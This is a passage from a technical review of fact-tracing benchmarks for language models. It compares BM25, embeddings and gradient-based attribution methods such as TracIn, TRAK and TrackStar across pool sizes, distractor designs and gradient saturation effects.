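| Unit normalization, optimizer correction and ordinary Hessian | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| Unit normalization and ordinary Hessian | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| Unit normalization only | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 |
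| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Unit normalization accounts for two-thirds of TrackStar's improvement over the plain dot product. In the small pool, its apparent value depended on the model and the measure. Akyürek and colleagues found that removing normalization from TracIn on the fine-tuned model lowered MRR by only 3.36 points out of 100 (standard deviation 4.89) but Recall@10 by 10.82 points. On the pretrained model, both measures fell by about 30 points. Someone who judged the fine-tuned model by MRR alone could reasonably have left out normalization.

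The optimizer correction and the ordinary Hessian approximation each add a little, and using both adds no more than using one. This makes sense because both reduce the weight of parameters whose gradients are usually large. Adjusting the Hessian to the queries adds another 0.070. This adjustment reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest gradient components that the queries share, out of 65,536 in total. Without it, the top results often resemble the prompt template. The adjustment needs a set of similar queries in advance, so TrackStar would lose this advantage on a single unusual question.

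BM25 and Gecko are far ahead of every gradient-based method. For 77% of queries, BM25 ranks a true proponent in the top ten out of 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar does so for half. The gap between BM25 and Gecko is less reliable, because it depends on the wording of the prompts. Chang and colleagues also tried two other sets of templates:

| Template for a birthplace | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar |
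|---|---|---|---|
| "[name] was born in the city of:" | 0.592 | 0.620 | 0.365 |
| "[name] was born in" | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.331 |
| "The birthplace of [name] is" | 0.603 | 0.579 | 0.299 |

Gecko leads only with the original templates. TrackStar comes last with all three, so its place in the order doesn't depend on the wording.

TrackStar's score rose with both the model's size and the amount of training, while the scores of BM25 and Gecko don't depend on the model. A gradient-based method that trails them by this much on an 8-billion-parameter model might therefore trail by less on a larger one.

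In the large search, compression may also make the gradient-based methods look worse than they are. Akyürek and colleagues had avoided compression because it would make the reason for a poor score unclear. A full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Projecting it to 65,536 numbers reduces it to 0.26 megabytes, and the whole collection then fits in about 5 terabytes. Scores had begun to level off at this projection size for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. They were still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model, but memory limits prevented a larger projection. Some of TrackStar's deficit may therefore come from the compression rather than the method.

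Missing labels also matter more in the full collection than in a small pool. A sentence that states the fact but lacks a label will seldom turn up by chance in a pool of 300. The full collection contains every such sentence, and each counts as a distractor, so a method that ranks one first gets a lower score for a correct result. Chang and colleagues found many missing labels in the original annotations, so they also labelled any sentence that contains the names of both the subject and the object, provided it comes from an abstract already linked to the fact. They acknowledge that this slightly biases the labels towards word matching, which is what BM25 does. MRR over a whole collection is therefore calculated exactly, but from imperfect labels.

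### Pools of about ten thousand texts

Between these extremes, *FASTTRACK* uses one pool of 10,000 examples for 100 queries from the Wikipedia benchmark. The pool contains every true proponent of the 100 queries, and the rest are random examples. If those queries have the usual average of 83 proponents each, proponents could make up as many as 8,300 of the 10,000 examples. Most of the distractors for one query would then be proponents of the other 99.

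*FASTTRACK* does not consult the language model whose facts it traces. It first groups the texts into clusters by their embeddings and has a chatbot model label each cluster with keywords. For each query, it finds the clusters with matching keywords and asks the chatbot model whether each text in them supports the query. The result is a set of texts without a ranking, so the evaluation uses the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned texts that are true proponents) and recall (the share of true proponents that the method returns). For the methods that produce a ranking, the paper reports the cut-off with the best F1:

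| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTTRACK | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| TracIn | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Embeddings | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

TracIn and embeddings did fairly well with 300 distractors and fail almost completely here, but the larger pool is only one possible reason. A high F1 requires finding all of a query's proponents, while a high MRR requires ranking only one of them highly. The evaluation also counts every version of a sentence as a proponent, whichever word is blanked out. The paper reports that TracIn can't find versions whose blank differs from the query's, because their gradients have little in common. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking whole sentences.

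The same paper tests size more cleanly on VITAMINC, a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia passages that support or contradict them. It kept the queries the same and added irrelevant passages to grow the collection from 10,000 to 100,000. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.53 for BM25 and from 0.91 to 0.88 for FASTTRACK. The comparison included no gradient-based method, so it doesn't show how much of TRAK's collapse came from size. TracIn was left out of all the VITAMINC tests because the claims and passages are hard to turn into matching blanks.

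Researchers keep pools small mainly because scoring takes a lot of computation. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes less. It trains the model briefly on the query and measures how the model's loss on each text changes, whereas the usual approach estimates how training on each text would change the loss on the query. Each text then needs only forward passes, in which the model reads the text and computes a loss, and no gradient. In tests on an image model, computing a gradient took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and used 5.36 times as much memory.

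The two questions have the same answer under the standard approximations, because $\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ doesn't change when the text and the query swap places. In practice, Ko and colleagues found that the two kinds of influence had a linear correlation of 0.97 to 1.00 across individual training images, for simple classifiers trained on three image datasets. The correlation between their rankings was lower, at 0.73 to 0.90. That may be enough to find mislabelled images, but it is weak evidence that the match is close enough for fact tracing over millions of texts, where the score depends on which few texts rank highest.

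The method has two further drawbacks in a very large pool. First, the change in a text's loss after a step on the query is, to a first approximation, proportional to the dot product of the two gradients without unit normalization, and that version scored 0.064 over 19.6 million sentences. Second, the mirrored method needs a new pass over the whole pool for every query, which would mean about 106 billion forward passes for the 5,415 queries of Chang and colleagues. TrackStar computes each text's compressed gradient once and reuses it.

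The studies show no consistent relation between pool size and BM25's lead. *DATE-LM* is a benchmark that adapts the Wikipedia queries to next-word models, and its row uses the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Study | Pool per query | Measure | BM25 | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Proponents + 300 distractors | MRR | 0.776 | 0.624 (TracIn, pretrained model) |
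| Park and colleagues | Proponents + 300 distractors | MRR | 0.77 | 0.42 (TRAK) |
| *DATE-LM* | 6,708 texts | MRR | 0.797 | 0.265 (gradient cosine) |
| *FASTTRACK* | 10,000 texts | F1 | 0.40 | 0.02 (TracIn) |
| Chang and colleagues | 19.6 million sentences | MRR | 0.592 | 0.365 (TrackStar) |

Among the four studies that report MRR, the gradient-based method reaches 80% and 55% of BM25's score with 300 distractors, 33% with 6,708 texts and 62% with 19.6 million. The last figure is higher because the method changed along with the pool, to TrackStar, which has corrections that its developers chose for large searches. Isolating the effect of pool size would require testing one method at several sizes with the same model and queries. If the method has already scored every sentence in a large collection, a researcher can do this without computing new gradients, by drawing smaller pools at random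 from those scores and recomputing the MRR for each.

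## Choosing the distractors

The contents of a pool can change which method wins, even when the pools are similar in size. In *DATE-LM*, BM25 wins easily in a pool of 6,708 texts but loses to the cosine between gradients in a pool of 5,473. The pools differ in several ways, so this result doesn't show what caused the reversal. Yu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by inventing the facts and adjusting the mix of texts.

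### Swapping the answers

Word overlap gives BM25 an advantage in the Wikipedia benchmark, and *DATE-LM* tries to remove it with false answers. Its texts come from the ROME data, a collection of short factual prompts with short answers. Its developers built the test in five steps:

1. They chose 20 pairs of related entities, such as Microsoft and Google or piano and guitar.
2. They held out a tenth of the prompts whose true answer was one of the chosen entities.
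3. In half of the remaining prompts for each entity, they replaced the true answer with its false partner. For example, "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" received the answer "Canada" in place of "Italy".
4. They added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the total to 5,473 texts, and fine-tuned each model on all of them.
5. They kept as queries only the held-out prompts to which the model gave the false answer in all five runs.

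One resulting query is "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", which the model completes with "Canada". The method has to find the texts that trained the model to replace Italy with Canada. One of them is the text about caciocavallo, which doesn't mention Ferrero and shares almost no words with the query apart from the false answer. It isn't a true proponent by the usual definition, because it doesn't state the fact. *DATE-LM* therefore tests whether a method can find the source of a learned substitution, which is closer to influence than to retrieval.

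| Method | Pythia-1B Recall@50 | Pythia-1B MRR | Llama-3.2-1B Recall@50 | Llama-3.2-1B MRR | Llama-3.1-8B Recall@50 | Llama-3.1-8B MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.771 | 0.236 | 0.683 | 0.313 | 0.826 |
| Embeddings from the model | 0.376 | 0.790 | 0.552 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 0.786 | 0.226 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.584 | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.970 |
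| LESS (cosine of compressed gradients) | 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.573 | 0.807 | 0.491 | 0.991 |
| DataInf (approximate Hessian) | 0.472 | 0.765 | 0.475 | 0.785 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.766 | 0.485 | 0.881 | – | – |

Recall@50 here must mean the share of a query's labelled texts that rank in the top 50. If it meant the share of queries with at least one labelled text in the top 50, an MRR of 0.970 would be impossible with a recall of 0.626.

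The gradient cosine beats BM25 on both measures with all three models. But with Pythia-1B, three of the other gradient-based methods have a slightly lower MRR than BM25, and with Llama-3.1-8B the plain dot product drops to 0.303. *DATE-LM*'s conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines is therefore too strong.

The margins on the smallest model also come from few queries. Given the sizes above, there were about 275 held-out prompts, and Pythia-1B gave the false answer to 9.1% of them, or about 25. With 25 queries, moving two from a very low rank to first place would raise MRR by more than the cosine's lead of 0.065. Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer to 43.6%, or about 120, so its results are more reliable. BM25's score also varies from model to model because each model has its own set of queries.

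The next table compares these results with those from *DATE-LM*'s pool of unaltered Wikipedia sentences, which includes 5,000 unrelated texts:

| Model | Method | Unaltered pool: Recall@50 | Unaltered pool: MRR | Swapped pool: Recall@50 | Swapped pool: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | BM25 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.305 | 0.771 |
| | Gradient cosine | 0.226 | 0.350 | 0.493 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BM25 | 0.858 | 0.797 | 0.236 | 0.683 |
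| | Gradient cosine | 0.129 | 0.265 | 0.584 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BM25 | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.313 | 0.826 |
| | Gradient cosine | 0.257 | 0.465 | 0.626 | 0.970 |

*DATE-LM* attributes the reversal to the loss of word overlap. BM25's recall falls by more than half with every model, which fits that explanation. The MRR figures fit it less well, because BM25's MRR changes little with Llama-3.1-8B and rises with Pythia-1B. The cosine wins on MRR mainly because its own MRR roughly doubles or triples.

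Several features of the swapped pool could improve the cosine's results. Each query has about 60 labelled texts, compared with at most ten in the unaltered pool, so a method has more chances to rank one first. All of those texts contain the same wrong answer, which probably gives them similar gradients. Because the facts are false, the model is very unlikely to have learned them before fine-tuning. Besides the word overlap, the comparison also changes the source of the texts, the definition of evidence and the number of labelled texts.

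Another task in *DATE-LM* isolates the effect of look-alikes better, although it concerns toxic training data, not facts. Each method must find a small number of unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. In one version, the pool also contains refusals, in which a toxic request receives a safe answer. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe text ranks above all the safe ones. With Pythia-1B and 70 unsafe texts, the gradient dot product scored 0.999. Adding 100 refusals, which made the pool 1% larger, lowered its score to 0.396. WildGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, fell only from 0.989 to 0.972.

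### Invented facts and look-alike texts

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), from Yu and colleagues, applies the same idea to facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on facts that appear nowhere else, and varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts and whether look-alikes were present. The benchmark has two tasks.

The function task teaches the model made-up functions that each return one fixed value. A document might explain, in the style of a tutorial or a cheat sheet, that the function f7 returns v7 for every whole number. The names f7 and v7 are new words that Yu and colleagues added to the model's vocabulary. A query reads "The output of f7(67) is". The fact documents never use the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100.

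The routing task teaches rules such as "a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap, otherwise to the Cedar queue". Each document contains the rule and eight worked cases. The query describes an unseen combination of properties and uses a different noun, such as "valise".

Only the function task has look-alikes. Each is a single line of the form "The output of g7(41) is v7" that copies the query's wording and answer but concerns another function. There is one for every fact document, so look-alikes make up half the pool. The Wikipedia benchmark's candidate sets also included texts with similar wording and texts with the same answer, but a CATT look-alike has both features.

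Three of CATT's pools contain exactly 500 texts. The scores are Recall@N, the share of a query's N true proponents that appear in the top N:

| Method | Functions, 10 documents per fact | Functions, 5 documents per fact, with look-alikes | Routing rules, 10 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
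| TracIn with unit normalization | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TrackStar | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Among gradient-based methods, TRAK does best on the functions, TracIn does best when half the texts are look-alikes, and EK-FAC does best on the routing rules. A developer who tested methods on only one of these pools could easily pick one that does badly on the others. TrackStar's low scores are for a reduced version that lacks the optimizer correction and the query adjustment.

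The next table follows the function task with 50 facts as the number of documents per fact grows:

| Pool | Method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without look-alikes | TRAK (4,000 numbers) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | TRAK (126,976 numbers) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| | BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
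| With look-alikes | TRAK (either size) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| | BM25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

TRAK falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 at its published setting, which compresses each gradient from 130 million numbers to 4,000. At the larger compressed size it still finds half of the documents, so much of the drop comes from compression. A random ranking scores 0.02 at every point in the upper half of the table, so chance can't explain the decline.

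The number of times the model read each document also changes along each row. Yu and colleagues trained nearly every model without look-alikes for about 1,000 steps, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. Each of the 50 documents contributed less to teaching the fact, so it may be reasonable for a method to give it a lower score.

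The number of facts matters less for most methods. With ten documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.12 at 25, 50 and 100 facts, and TRAK had 0.32, 0.24 and 0.16. EK-FAC is an exception, with a recall of 0.62, 0.67 and 0.22, which means it fell by two-thirds between 50 and 100 facts.

### Evidence in a few words

To find out why the gradient-based methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. This is possible because the gradient for each layer is a sum of one term per token. The contributions show which tokens produce the score, but they don't predict what the score would be without a token, since the model's processing of each token also depends on the earlier ones.

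The useful signal turned out to sit in very few places, mainly where the document gives the answer. The standard score averages over the whole document, so hundreds of irrelevant tokens can drown it out. Suppose three texts have these (invented) contributions:

| Text | Contributions | Average over all tokens | Average of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document that teaches the fact (240 tokens) | 8 on each of three tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.10 | 2.40 |
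| Document on another function (240 tokens) | 0.12 on every token | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Look-alike (12 tokens) | 2 on one token, 0 elsewhere | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The document that teaches the fact comes last under the usual average and first when only the ten highest contributions count.

The example also shows why the look-alikes lower recall so much. They average about 12 tokens and the fact documents about 240, so dividing by length favours the look-alikes about twentyfold. Summing the contributions instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's mean recall with look-alikes from 0.06 to 0.44. CATT's look-alikes therefore test resistance to both similar wording and short texts, and longer look-alikes might give quite different results.

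TRAK has the additional problem of giving look-alikes more weight than fact documents. It weights each text by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The weight was 0.007 to 0.009 for the fact documents, which the model had almost memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the look-alikes. This gave the look-alikes an advantage of about 20 to 1. The model probably does badly on look-alikes because it can't predict which function and number a line will mention.

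### Why cross-entropy mutes confident words

Like averaging, saturation weakens the signal, because the model is often confident in its predictions of the tokens that state a well-learned fact. The $(1-p)$ factor behind saturation comes from cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss.

The model gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $y$ be the correct token and $p$ its probability. Cross-entropy and the negative log-odds loss are

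$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p=-z_y+\log\sum_{j}e^{z_j}$$

$$L_{\text{NLO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

They differ only in whether the sum includes the correct token. Differentiating with respect to the raw scores gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad(i\neq y)$$

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NLO}}}{\partial z_y}=-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{NLO}}}{\partial z_i}=\frac{p_i}{1-p}\quad(i\neq y)$$

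Every entry for cross-entropy is $(1-p)$ times the matching entry for negative log-odds. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the model's parameters have the same ratio:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the correct one has a probability of 0.98 while the others have 0.015 and 0.005. The cross-entropy derivatives with respect to the logits are −0.02, 0.015 and 0.005, and the negative log-odds derivatives are −1, 0.75 and 0.25. The two vectors point in the same direction, but the negative log-odds vector is 50 times as long. As the correct token's probability approaches 1, the cross-entropy derivatives approach 0, while the length of the negative log-odds vector stays between 1 and 1.41.

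In a CATT document, the model predicts the answer v7 confidently because it has been trained to predict it. Under cross-entropy, the ten highest-scoring positions in a fact document contained the answer 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. Under negative log-odds, they contained it 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance.

### Two repairs and their limits

Yu and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with negative log-odds when computing the gradients and scored each document by the average of its ten highest token contributions. The table gives Recall@N, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact:

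| Task | Method | Standard score | Top 10 tokens only | Negative log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Functions with look-alikes | Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
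| Routing rules | Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Across the six methods to which both repairs apply, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. On the function task, changing the loss was almost enough when there were no look-alikes, but with look-alikes the dot product needed both repairs, because changing the loss doesn't remove the bias towards short texts. TrackStar still scored low with both repairs. Yu and colleagues suspect that its normalization gives short texts extra weight, but they haven't tested this.

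The repairs have drawbacks. Someone has to choose how many tokens to keep, and real training data has no labels to guide the choice. The best number was larger for the routing rules than for the functions. CATT also tests only single-token answers, and its models are unusual. Fine-tuning with look-alikes lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5% to 19.7%, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

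A more serious doubt is that Chang and colleagues found almost the opposite when they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They improved TRAK, which also uses log-odds gradients, by restoring the $(1-p)$ factor for each word, whereas Yu and colleagues improved their scores by removing it.

The models' confidence may explain the difference. TRAK's weight for the Wikipedia sentences was between 0.6 and 1.0, so the model gave their words an average probability of 0.4 at most. For CATT's fact documents, the average was above 0.99. In ordinary text, the few words that a model predicts with confidence are mostly word endings and stock phrases, which reveal little about any fact. In CATT, the model also predicts the answers with confidence. Negative log-odds also improved Yu and colleagues' retraining results on the Wikipedia benchmark, but they first excluded the format markers around each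 answer because the model predicted them almost perfectly. They tested only models fine-tuned on the texts being ranked, so it is unclear whether their repairs would help in a search over millions of sentences.

### Word overlap as a property of the pool

BM25 is close to perfect throughout CATT because each function has a unique name that appears in both the query and the documents. In the largest pool, 50 of the 5,000 texts contain "f7" and at least half contain "output". By the BM25 formula given earlier, a match on "f7" has a weight of 4.6 and a match on "output" at most 0.7. The look-alikes share the query's common words but not the function name, so they hurt gradient-based methods much more than BM25. BM25's small decline to 0.89 probably comes from the number in the query, which also appears in some look-alikes but never in a fact document.

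The useful quantity is therefore the number of rare words that the evidence shares with the query and the distractors lack, not the total number of shared words. *DATE-LM* lowers BM25's recall by giving the evidence a different subject from the query. CATT keeps the subject and copies the rest, and Yu and colleagues themselves call for datasets in which word overlap isn't a reliable shortcut. *DataDignity* uses FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Its distractors include "anti-documents", which stay on the same topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. These can contain the subject's name from the query, so the name alone no longer identifies the evidence.

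A published score should therefore come with the kinds and proportions of distractors as well as their number. For two of the pools above, that description would look like this:

| Pool | Texts | Evidence per query | Distractors per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DATE-LM*, swapped answers | 5,473 | About 60 | 3,000 unrelated facts; about 1,200 true facts about the swapped entities; about 1,200 facts with other swaps |
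| CATT functions with look-alikes, 50 documents per fact | 5,000 | 50 | 2,450 documents on other functions; 2,450 look-alikes with another answer; 50 look-alikes with the same answer |

The description should also include the lengths of the texts, because short look-alikes affected the averaged scores. BM25's score measures how much word overlap reveals the answer, and it takes little compute.

The 50 look-alikes with the same answer make up only 1% of the CATT pool, but they can fill the whole top 50 and reduce Recall@N to zero. An average over all distractors can hide this failure. For TracIn with negative log-odds gradients, Yu and colleagues report a 0.86 probability that a true proponent outranks a randomly chosen other text. Against the look-alikes written for the same query, the probability is 0.13, and the method's recall is 0.06. A separate score for each kind of distractor would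 expose such a weakness.

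## Checking the benchmark text against the training data

A fact-tracing benchmark labels certain texts as the source of a fact, and the labels are right only if the model learned the fact from those texts. A text mismatch is a difference between the texts in the pool and the texts from which the model learned the fact. It can take three forms, each with its own test:

- Earlier learning: the model knew the fact from other text before it trained on the pool. To test for this, ask the model the question before fine-tuning.
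- Unseen text: the model never trained on the sentences in the pool, although it may have trained on other texts that state the same facts. To test for this, search the training corpus for the exact sentences.
- Different form: the pool holds single sentences, while the model learned from long web pages. To test for this, score the same statement in both forms and compare its ranks.

### Facts that the model already knew

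The mT5 experiment is the clearest case of earlier learning. Akyürek and colleagues write that mT5's pretraining corpus, mC4, includes all of Wikipedia. That may be too strong, because *A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2021) describes mC4 as a subset of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a subset needn't contain every article. But mT5's pretraining had clearly covered much of the same information, since its accuracy on the queries was 24.3% before fine-tuning and 47.42% after. If the two figures are comparable and fine-tuning erased no answers, the model could already answer about half of the queries that it got right at the end. For those queries, it learned little or nothing from the labeled sentences.

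Such facts cause saturation, which leaves their gradients with little signal. TracIn shows why. In its basic form, it divides the fall in the query's loss among the training steps:

$$L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T)\;\approx\;\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, $z_t$ the text used in that step and $\eta_t$ the step size. If fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss falls from 4.61 to 0.01, which leaves 4.60 of credit to divide among the texts. If the probability was already 0.95, the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01, which leaves only 0.04. The true proponents then share about a hundredth as much credit, and noise in the gradients can easily exceed it.

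A small query gradient does no harm by itself when the answer is a single word, because it shrinks the score of every text by the same factor. The damage comes from the texts. Take an invented query gradient of (1, 0) and a sentence in which the fact's word contributes $2(1-p)$ in the query's direction and the other words contribute (0, 1). Compare it with a rival sentence that doesn't state the fact and has the gradient (0.1, 1):

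| Text | Gradient | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| States the fact, $p=0.5$ | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| States the fact, $p=0.99$ | (0.02, 1) | 0.02 |
| Rival sentence | (0.1, 1) | 0.10 |

Once the model has learned the fact, the rival ranks first. Unit normalization helps only if the model now predicts the whole sentence with high confidence, so that all the contributions shrink together.

BM25 doesn't use a model, so it is unaffected by when mT5 learned a fact. Its MRR was 77.55 for facts that mT5 learned in fine-tuning and 77.62 for facts learned in pretraining.

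TracIn's better MRR with pretraining checkpoints than with fine-tuning ones (62.38 against 48.56) fits this account in part. The three pretraining checkpoints came from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300. Akyürek and colleagues say that pretraining ran for 80,000 steps, while *A Simple Recipe* gives one million for all mT5 models, but on either figure the model was still early in training and had most facts left to learn. The fine-tuning checkpoints came from steps 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000, so if the model learned a fact before step 5,000, all of these gradients were taken after it had done so. Each pretraining checkpoint used alone also scored higher than every fine-tuning checkpoint used alone (54.77 to 62.98 against 47.30 to 49.07).

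Recall@10 fits the saturation explanation less well, because it hardly differed between the two sets of checkpoints. This and the reversed order for facts learned in pretraining suggest that saturation is only part of the cause.

Chang and colleagues provide a second look at the effect, because they split their results over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences by whether the model answered the query correctly. The last column gives the difference relative to the score for correct answers:

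| Method | MRR, model right | MRR, model wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.591 | 0.593 | +0.3% |
| Gecko | 0.611 | 0.641 | +5% |
| Plain dot product | 0.055 | 0.086 | +56% |
| Unit normalization only | 0.258 | 0.286 | +11% |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 | +6% |

Gecko doesn't use the model under study, so its 5% can't come from saturation. The queries that the model got wrong must be slightly easier for other reasons. Saturation can therefore explain little of TrackStar's 6%, but it seems to hurt the plain dot product badly. Splitting queries by whether the model got them right is coarse, however, because a model can answer correctly with a probability far below 1.

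Saturation should affect common facts most. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed Ai2's open model OLMo through six checkpoints and found that the model recalls frequent facts more reliably and learns many of them early. Chang and colleagues found that when a fact has at least 10,000 mentions in C4, a smaller share of TrackStar's top results state it. They suspect saturation but also blame bad queries such as "City is located in the following country:".

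### Testing what a model knew beforehand

A test that checks only the model's single best answer, unlike the top-three rule of Akyürek and colleagues, can misclassify many facts as unknown. In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked open models 1,303 factual questions, then drew 20 random answers to each question a model got wrong. Their percentages imply that OLMo2-7B failed 692 questions at first but answered 218 of them (32%) correctly at least once in 20 tries. For OLMo2-32B, the figures are 199 of 479 (42%). Some of these correct answers were surely lucky guesses, but many of the facts were probably partly known.

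*LUMOS* (2026) applies a stricter filter to find facts that are new to OLMo 2. It starts with events after the model's release, asks three sizes of the model each question, and collects 11 answers from each. For fact tracing, it would be more informative to record the probability of the correct answer before fine-tuning and report each method's score for several ranges of that probability, because the strength of the gradient depends on it.

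An evaluator can also check the pretraining data for signs of earlier learning. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) compared fine-tuning data with OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. For data on professional knowledge, 27.4% of the items had no counterpart in the corpus and 18.4% conflicted with it. These rates were high compared with those for other kinds of data, so most fine-tuning data may already be in the pretraining text in some form. Because the corpus holds about five trillion tokens, the comparison covered only passages that a search step had retrieved, and some items counted as missing may be present.

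### Made-up facts in FTRACE-Synth

Akyürek and colleagues tried to rule out earlier learning with FTRACE-Synth, a benchmark of invented facts. It has 5,000 entities known only by number and links them at random through 37 relations taken from T-REx, so the model can't infer one fact from another. Each entity has four spellings. Entity 4 appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". Each relation has two wordings, such as "was born in" and a statement about someone's birth place. The training set states 50,000 of these facts, two per example. mT5 answered none of the queries before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

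The results for the fine-tuned model reverse the order found on Wikipedia sentences:

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, FTRACE-Synth | True proponents in the top ten, FTRACE-Synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 48.56 | 100.00 | 99.50% |
| Embeddings | 64.29 | 99.58 | 97.12% |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 | 52.02% |
| Guessing by answer | 14.50 | 36.47 | 30.43% |

FTRACE-Synth made every fact new and also reduced the overlap in wording between queries and evidence, so its results don't establish that TracIn works once the facts are new. The varied entity spellings alone explain much of BM25's result. A query has 62 true proponents on average, and if the spellings are evenly mixed, only one in 16 uses the query's spelling of both entities. That gives BM25 about four easy matches per query. Four are enough for a high MRR, which depends only on the highest-ranked one, but they can't fill a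 top ten.

The embedding method's MRR also rose, from 64.29 to 99.58, even though it uses no gradients and so can't be affected by saturation in the way described above. Something other than the removal of saturation must have made the synthetic test easier, perhaps the regular sentence templates. Even guessing by answer did more than twice as well on the synthetic test as on Wikipedia text.

In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, standard gradient-based methods trailed BM25 on invented functions whose unique names appear in both the query and the evidence, so novelty alone did not put gradients ahead. That study also used a different model and measure, though. A direct test would give every FTRACE-Synth entity a single spelling and change nothing else. If TracIn still beat BM25, the novelty of the facts would better explain its lead, and if BM25 caught up, the wording would. Akyürek and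 colleagues don't report such a test.

### Sentences that the model never trained on

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and tested it on T-REx sentences from Wikipedia, which may not be in C4. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Its filters removed lines without closing punctuation, lines of fewer than three words, documents of fewer than five sentences, documents containing a word from a list of offensive terms, and documents that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. A Wikipedia sentence may be missing because the crawler skipped the page, a filter removed it or an editor had reworded it. It may still be in C4 if another website copied it.

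A gradient-based method can still score a sentence that isn't in the training data, but the score means something different. The influence function estimates how the loss on the query would change if a text's weight in the training set changed by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each text in a set of $n$ has weight $1/n$, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$ corresponds to removing a text that the model trained on. A text outside the set has no weight to remove, so its score can only estimate the effect of adding it, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=+1/n$.

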